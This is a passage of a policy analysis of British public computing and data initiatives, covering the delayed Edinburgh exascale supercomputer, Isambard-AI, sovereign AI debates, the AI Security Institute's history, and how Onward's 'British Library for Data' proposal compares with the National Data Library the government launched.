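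Paperwork can't explain all of the delay. Builders are increasing the computer room's power capacity from 6 to 30 megawatts. The supercomputer will have 24 of these, about 14 times Edinburgh Airport's average consumption. Construction began in earnest only in 2026, and EPCC's *AI Minister marks milestone on supercomputer build* (2026) records that the frame was completed that September. Even if a contract had been signed in 2025, the supercomputer would have had to wait for the building, but it is harder to see why the bidding had to wait as well.

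The delay affects researchers because UKRI decided to close ARCHER2, the existing national service at Edinburgh, in November 2026, more than a year before its replacement arrives. Mark Parsons, EPCC's director, calls the decision inexplicable, though he says the slow progress has given scientists time to adapt their software to GPUs. Parsons also chairs the group buying the new machine, the first time EPCC has had a part in such a purchase, so experts have gained some of the influence that Nixon wanted for them. The winning bid will determine the full specification, and it isn't yet certain that Britain will get an exascale computer.

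### Isambard-AI and the AI Research Resource

AI researchers have fared better through the AI Research Resource, which began with two machines, Isambard-AI in Bristol and Dawn in Cambridge. Ministers chose Bristol in September 2023, and Isambard-AI was fully running by July 2025. That took less than two years without the exemption Nixon proposed, which weakens the claim that the standard process was bound to take longer. However, Isambard-AI was a smaller purchase and had strong political backing in the months around Sunak's AI summit.

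The UK government says that its public computers can process in one second what would take the entire global population 80 years. If everyone did one calculation a second, that would be about 2 × 10^19 operations, or twenty times the exascale threshold. But AI training can use much less precise arithmetic than most scientific simulation, and chips perform it many times faster. The exascale threshold refers to high-precision arithmetic, and Isambard-AI falls well short of it. Britain now has a powerful computer for AI, but its climate scientists and engineers have not yet received the one they were promised.

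Labour soon adopted larger plans for AI compute than those it had cancelled. Within days of the election, it commissioned Matt Clifford, a member of Onward's steering committee, to write a national plan. The UK government published this in January 2025 as the *AI Opportunities Action Plan*, which recommended expanding the AI Research Resource at least twentyfold by 2030. The government endorsed that recommendation five months after shelving £500 million for the same facility. In July 2025, DSIT's *UK Compute Roadmap* described public computing as "a fragmented system in need of direction and rejuvenation".

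The Spectator reported in February 2026 that an audit had found 75% of the Action Plan's proposals already delivered. That is a good rate for Whitehall, but a new committee counts as much as a new supercomputer in a tally of proposals, and the expensive ones tend to be delivered last.

In June 2026 Kendall launched a £1.1 billion AI Hardware Plan. It included £750 million for a national AI supercomputer, which Astro Awani's *UK peruntuk AS$1 bilion bangunkan superkomputer nasional dengan AI* (2026) describes as new money. The machine will be at Edinburgh and should be running by 2030, according to AiF's *Великобритания создаст национальный суперкомпьютер для ИИ за 750 млн фунтов* (2026). Reeves had announced the same sum and site a year earlier, but the later date and the description as new money suggest a second computer.

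Britain would need private computing capacity as well as public machines. The Tony Blair Institute's *Sovereignty, Security, Scale* predicts a serious compute gap and recommends that the government make private investment in data centres less risky and spread it across the regions. Treasury approval of public purchases has little bearing on this private investment.

### Owning, sharing or buying AI

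In 2021 the government adopted a scheme called Own-Collaborate-Access for deciding whether Britain should own a technology, develop it with allies or buy access to it. Owning a technology amounts to sovereign capability, meaning the state can use it without depending on a foreign government or company. Nixon and colleagues found that ministers hardly used the scheme. Neither the 2021 National AI Strategy nor the 2023 AI White Paper said which category AI belonged to, and the government had told a House of Lords committee that the scheme was only a "concept".

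The semiconductor strategy was clearer. Britain would buy most chips, work with other countries on research and skills, and own capability in a few areas such as chip design. This suggests that "AI" is too broad a category for a single choice between buying, collaborating and owning. A country might own a data centre full of American chips and use it to run a model licensed from a foreign company.

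Nixon and colleagues proposed a Technology Futures and Intelligence Unit to help ministers work out an answer, but didn't offer one themselves. The unit would belong jointly to DSIT and the Cabinet Office and replace a smaller team in the Government Office for Science. Its staff would assess progress in the five priority technologies at home and abroad, look further ahead at other technologies, and build relations with private laboratories. In time they might also challenge existing policies. The model was Singapore's Centre for Strategic Futures, which works in the prime minister's office and is free to study matters that are important but not yet urgent.

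Nixon and colleagues used the case of Huawei to argue for the forecasting unit. British security officials had judged that they could manage the risk of using the Chinese company's equipment in 5G networks, and ministers agreed but later reversed the decision. Nixon and colleagues think the officials were right in the short term but overlooked the danger of a future monopoly. By their own account, though, a revolt by Conservative MPs largely forced the reversal. Better forecasts might have helped, but ministers were also responding to political pressure, which no forecasting unit could supply.

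By April 2026 the government had loosely defined AI sovereignty. Kendall said in *Rebuilding Britain for the new world* that it meant "greater control" but not isolation. The government launched a £500 million Sovereign AI Fund the same month. US technology companies held an estimated £8 billion of UK government contracts, according to UKTN's *The UK's AI future depends on more than compute* (2026).

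Two months later, a decision made abroad cut British firms off from Anthropic models that some had begun to build on. The University of Bristol's *UK Sovereign AI* calls this "the entire case for sovereign AI in a single event", since someone else can switch off the AI that a country rents. Bristol has an obvious interest in that conclusion because it hosts Isambard-AI. The incident does show that access can fail suddenly, the risk Nixon and colleagues wanted ministers to think about. But a larger British supercomputer wouldn't have replaced the missing models, because Britain does very little frontier AI development.

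A paper publicised by the University of Surrey compares the situation with satellite navigation. Europe paid for its own system, Galileo, because the United States might deny it the GPS signal. A frontier model would be harder to duplicate because, unlike a navigation system, it needs several times more computing power every year to stay useful. Chatham House's *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026) puts building leverage first among its priorities for Burnham's government. Building leverage seems more realistic than owning everything, and it is closer to the "collaborate" option.

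### The Taskforce and the laboratories

Nixon and colleagues mostly wanted the state to know more about frontier AI. They praised the Foundation Model Taskforce for its outside leader and its freedom to make decisions quickly, features the government had copied from the pandemic-era Vaccine Taskforce. They also welcomed Sunak's announcement in June 2023 that frontier laboratories had given the government early access to their models to help it build better evaluations, and wanted similar arrangements for other technologies.

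None of their ten recommendations sets safety rules for AI models. The White Paper had rejected a dedicated AI regulator in favour of five principles for existing regulators, and Nixon and colleagues didn't dispute this. The Meralis, however, had called for a regulator in May. Early access of the kind Sunak described depends on the companies' consent. Officials may discover that a model is dangerous but have no power to stop its release, and Nixon and colleagues didn't discuss what officials should do then.

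The Taskforce has outlasted most of the initiatives around it. By October 2023 it was the Frontier AI Taskforce, and Donelan was presenting its safety research as a way to speed up the use of AI, much as safety rules had made people willing to fly. It became the AI Safety Institute that November and the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Starmer "poured resources" into it, in The Spectator's words, even though Sunak had created it. It cost much less than a supercomputer, and prime ministers took a personal interest in it, which probably protected it better than any approval process could have.

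When Burnham abolished DSIT in July 2026, the AI Security Institute moved to the Cabinet Office. That September, the Cabinet Office announced that Jade Leung, the institute's new Vice-Chair, would also be security adviser to a new AI Taskforce (*Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). In *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*, Ball (2026) describes responsibility for technology as scattered across government. Money for the Edinburgh supercomputer comes through UKRI, now under the business department, while the Cabinet Office is responsible for AI security. Nixon's exemption would have given one science secretary the final say over spending on both.

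## The "British Library for Data" and the National Data Library

AI models need data to learn from as well as the processing power that supercomputers such as Isambard-AI supply. In early May 2024, Bektimirova and Nixon proposed a "British Library for Data" in a blog post. It would be a secure central store of anonymised public service records that start-ups and scientists could use to build models. About six weeks later, Labour promised a National Data Library in its manifesto. The service that opened under that name in June 2026 is much more modest than the one Onward proposed.

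### What Onward proposed

Britain has the world's third-largest pool of data, after the United States and China, according to Tufts University research cited in City A.M.'s *Calls for a 'British Library' of the public's data grow*. Much of it was no use for AI. In *The UK needs to build a British data library*, Jones describes the data as often inconsistent, outdated, hard to find or inaccessible. A good catalogue helps people find data, but inconsistent records also need cleaning, and someone with authority has to release the inaccessible ones.

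Onward wanted one institution to collect datasets from across the public sector, check their quality and put them into a form that AI developers could use. In *Nobody knows what the National Data Library is (not even the government)*, the technology writer James O'Malley gives Onward's example of anonymised NHS scans in a single format, which developers could use to train software to spot particular illnesses. The library would probably start with NHS data and later add records on tax, benefits, crime, immigration, emissions and household utilities. Archives, universities and companies could contribute too. Onward suggested putting the library within UKRI and, by O'Malley's account, making it part of the AI Research Resource, so that researchers could get data and computing power from the same programme.

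Onward partly modelled the library on the US National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, then a pilot, which let AI researchers use data from US government bodies. Onward suggested paying for the British version from a £90 million fund for research on administrative data, the records that public bodies create in their routine work. City A.M. pointed out that the American scheme was in line for $800 million a year for three years. The comparison is a little unfair because the American scheme also provides computing power. Even so, £90 million looks very low for cleaning and protecting the records of the NHS and the tax authority, and the fund already had a purpose.

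City A.M. reported support from "a number of business groups and MPs", but named only Matt Warman, a Conservative MP and former digital minister, and Dom Hallas of the Startup Coalition, which lobbies for young technology companies. Donelan, still science secretary, told the newspaper that she was "open to all ideas".

### The rest of *Future Frontiers*

The post was an early extract from *Future Frontiers*, which Onward still described as an "upcoming paper" when City A.M. covered the library proposal. The full paper came out after the election, so its first recommendation went to Labour ministers, whose manifesto had already promised something close to it.

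Bektimirova and Nixon chose a niche for four of the five priority technologies and advised dropping the fifth, telecoms. In quantum technology they chose sensing and photonics (the use of light to carry or process information), in semiconductors chip design and next-generation chips, and in engineering biology its overlap with AI. For AI they chose foundation models, which are not much of a niche because the largest American companies were competing to build them. They presumably meant models for particular uses, because *How to build a National Data Library*, by the Open Data Institute, quotes the phrase "tailored foundation models" from the original post. A library of public records makes more sense for those than for a general chatbot, which can learn mostly from the web. A model that reads British medical scans, for example, benefits from training on such scans.

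Bektimirova and Nixon also recommended creating a National Engineering Biology Institute, a research fund for advanced semiconductors and a quantum "Catapult", which would join a network of public centres that help companies turn research into products. According to Onward, the network's budget was an eighth of that of the German scheme it copied. They also proposed a scheme called AI Catalyst to simplify researchers' access to compute, wider use of the Global Talent visa, and an annual government assessment of its priority technologies. In their complaint about regulators, they noted that in 2023 the medicines agency assessed only 26% of clinical trial applications within 30 days, against a target of 98%.

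Bektimirova and Nixon thought the AI Safety Institute was unlikely to lead in safety evaluations, and wanted it to focus on foundational research and international standards. In *Wired for Success*, they had been keener on the government's evaluation work.

### Where Labour got the idea

Peter Kyle, then Labour's shadow science secretary, announced the National Data Library at London Tech Week on 12 June 2024, the day before the manifesto launch described in Decision Marketing's *Labour vows to put tech and AI at the heart of economy*. The Entrepreneurs Network's *Data with Destiny* quotes him as saying the library would "bring together existing data programmes", put a minister in charge of them and give "accredited researchers and innovators" better access. The quoted passage mentions neither Onward nor AI. The manifesto likewise referred to existing research programmes and better public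 services.

The data analyst Tom Forth (2025) credits Bektimirova and Nixon, and calls two months "from posting to policy" a "fantastic achievement". His evidence is the order of events. The Open Data Institute says only that people have credited Onward with the concept. *Governing in the Age of AI* (2025), a plan for the library published jointly by the Tony Blair Institute and The Entrepreneurs Network, makes the most direct claim, stating that Onward's proposal "led to" Labour's commitment. But Bektimirova co-wrote that plan, so she was describing her own influence. None of these accounts quotes anyone from Labour on where the party got the idea.

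The names are similar and the timing fits. Labour had probably heard of the proposal, because City A.M. asked the party in May whether it supported the idea. But the contents match less well, and Kyle's version sounds closer to Administrative Data Research UK, a public body set up in 2018 that helps academics get access to departments' data. The government had also run data.gov.uk, a central website for public datasets, since 2010. In late May 2024, the Tony Blair Institute, which has much closer ties to Labour than Onward does, published a plan for a National Data Trust for health data.

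Onward may well have supplied the name, or at least made it familiar. The case that it supplied the policy is weaker, partly because Labour didn't yet have much of one. Months after the election, none of the people O'Malley asked could tell him what the library would be, though they might have been expected to know.

### What the government built

The AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025 recommended that the government quickly identify at least five valuable public datasets for AI developers. That June, DSIT announced over £100 million for the library. The following January, DSIT's progress update, *National Data Library* (2026), listed five "kickstarter" projects. Two were close to Onward's purpose. One would explore making the National Archives' legal data ready for AI, so that small businesses could get cheap legal guidance, and the other would help more organisations use Met Office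 weather data with AI tools. The other three dealt with energy bills, social care, and support for people with long-term health conditions who want to work.

In June 2026 ministers relaunched data.gov.uk as the National Data Library. Ian Murray, the digital minister, told O'Malley that the library was "essentially the top skin for what we've already got" and the existing site was "a bit of a mess" (*We finally (sort of) know what the National Data Library is*). At launch the library offered only non-personal, aggregated data, according to Global Government Forum's *UK launches National Data Library with early years kickstarter project*.

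Lanman and Panayotova (2026) report in *The National Data Library* that a test of 250,260 links that June found possible errors in 89,217. The team has since removed over 60,000 broken links and fixed others, cutting the share that don't work from over 30% to about 7%. It has also written more than 80 pages that guide users to the best data on common topics.

All this helps people find data, most of which they could already download. *The National Data Library roadmap* (2026) rules out, for now, hosting data, providing tools to exchange it, or requiring other public bodies to publish it. In October 2026 the Conservative MP Ben Spencer asked how many datasets the library had opened to accredited researchers and to commercial developers, and how long they typically waited for access. The minister replied, in UK Parliament's *Research* (2026), that the site listed over 46,000 datasets, most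 of them available instantly, and that the government didn't track dealings between organisations when a publisher had to grant a licence. Slow access to restricted data was one of Kyle's main complaints in 2024, and the government apparently has no figures to show whether access has become faster.

Parts of Onward's idea appear in other programmes. The Health Data Research Service, with up to £600 million from the government and the Wellcome Trust, should begin work by December 2026 and be fully running four years later. It will give researchers a single secure route to regional and national health datasets. The January update also included a commitment to link Isambard-AI to a data facility described as a "British Library for the AI age". If that facility works as described, it will be closer to Bektimirova and Nixon's proposal than the National Data Library is.

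The Government Chief Data Officer has run the National Data Library from the culture department since DSIT was abolished, according to *National Data Library Expert Advisory Group* (2026). The culture department is also responsible for the British Library. The advisory group, which Hallas co-chaired, ended in September 2026.

### One central store or many linked ones

The main design dispute was whether to gather the data in one place. A central store lets one team clean everything to the same standard, and lets developers train a model without negotiating with a dozen organisations, but a central store also gives attackers a single target. Jones supported Onward's plan but noted that hackers had attacked the British Library itself the year before, and that stolen NHS patient data had recently appeared on the dark web.

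In a federated system, by contrast, each organisation keeps its own data, and the library provides a catalogue, common rules and a secure way to link records. OpenSAFELY, which Ben Goldacre's team at Oxford built for studying GP records, shows how this can work. Researchers write their analysis without seeing any patient's file, and the system runs it where the records are held and releases only summary results. *A National Data Library* (Goldacre, Bacon and Stokes, December 2024) proposed a "modular approach" to the new library. *Goldacre warns Labour against 'monolithic' national data library* (Grove) reports that the non-profit Icebreaker One also had an objection. It thought the library could be a "lame duck" because researchers already had many places to find public data.

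Experts at a government roundtable that October had also preferred linking datasets to duplicating them. They wanted to start small and to compensate departments for the work of preparing data, according to the notes in the Government Office for Science's *National Data Library* (2025). By February 2025 Bektimirova had moved to a similar view. In their plan, she and the Tony Blair Institute rejected "a giant data lake" and proposed leaving departments in control of their own data. They presented the plan as a continuation of Onward's vision, but dropped the central platform that had defined the original proposal.

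She was probably right to change her mind, though linked data are less convenient for training AI. A model has to run through large amounts of data many times and can memorise some of it, which makes it harder to guarantee that only harmless results leave the secure system. One solution is to put powerful computers next to the data, as the government is trying to do with Isambard-AI.

A linked system also depends on departments' cooperation. The 2025 plan would put "National Data Librarians" inside departments to prepare data, and have a single committee decide every access request within two weeks. It also called for an Act of Parliament to make the library an independent body. O'Malley thinks the lack of power to make departments open their data may be the biggest missed opportunity so far. He contrasts this with the early Government Digital Service, which could refuse other departments'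 digital spending. Murray told him the approach was "more carrot than stick". In 2023 Nixon and his colleagues wanted other departments' research spending to need the science secretary's approval. A library that relies on departments' data probably needs that kind of authority even more.

### Privacy, cost and who profits

Onward proposed to protect privacy by using anonymised data, with "robust privacy-preserving mechanisms" and clear rules on access. Anonymising helps, but even with names removed, a date of birth, a postcode and a few hospital visits may be enough to identify someone. Linking datasets adds more identifying information.

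DSIT commissioned Ipsos to research public attitudes through ten focus groups and ten interviews in early 2025. The *National Data Library Report* (2026) found that participants wanted to know who would get which data and why, preferred anonymised or aggregate data, and wanted a chance to opt in or out. The study is too small to show how common these views are. Forth suspects that the public cares more about efficient government than about privacy.

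Bektimirova's 2025 plan has more detailed safeguards than the original proposal, including a public register of approved projects, a "Reader Pass" that gives trusted users wider access, and a register of people who misuse data. Within three to five years, it would also bring in identifiable data, under strict safeguards, and use consistent personal identifiers across government. That would make services easier to join up, but it is very different from the anonymised store that Onward proposed and from what the Ipsos participants preferred.

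The plan's estimate of a £1 billion return on an initial £200 million, spent on ten uses of linked data, is optimistic. The fivefold return comes from Administrative Data Research UK's past work, so the estimate is right only if new projects return as much per pound as earlier ones, which may have been the easiest or most valuable. Forth expects the library to cost taxpayers a lot and thinks its supporters should defend it on that basis.

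Tennison (2025) argues in *The National Data Library and public benefit* that when companies build products from public records, the public should get value in return. The 2025 plan suggests tiered access fees but opposes making the library a marketplace for government data. Forth is sceptical of charging at all. He has never seen a marketplace for government data work, and thinks that only NHS data would sell, mostly to the large, often foreign companies that would worry the public most. When O'Malley asked Murray in June 2026 whether he had a rule for deciding which data should be free and which the government should charge for, the minister replied, "No, not yet".
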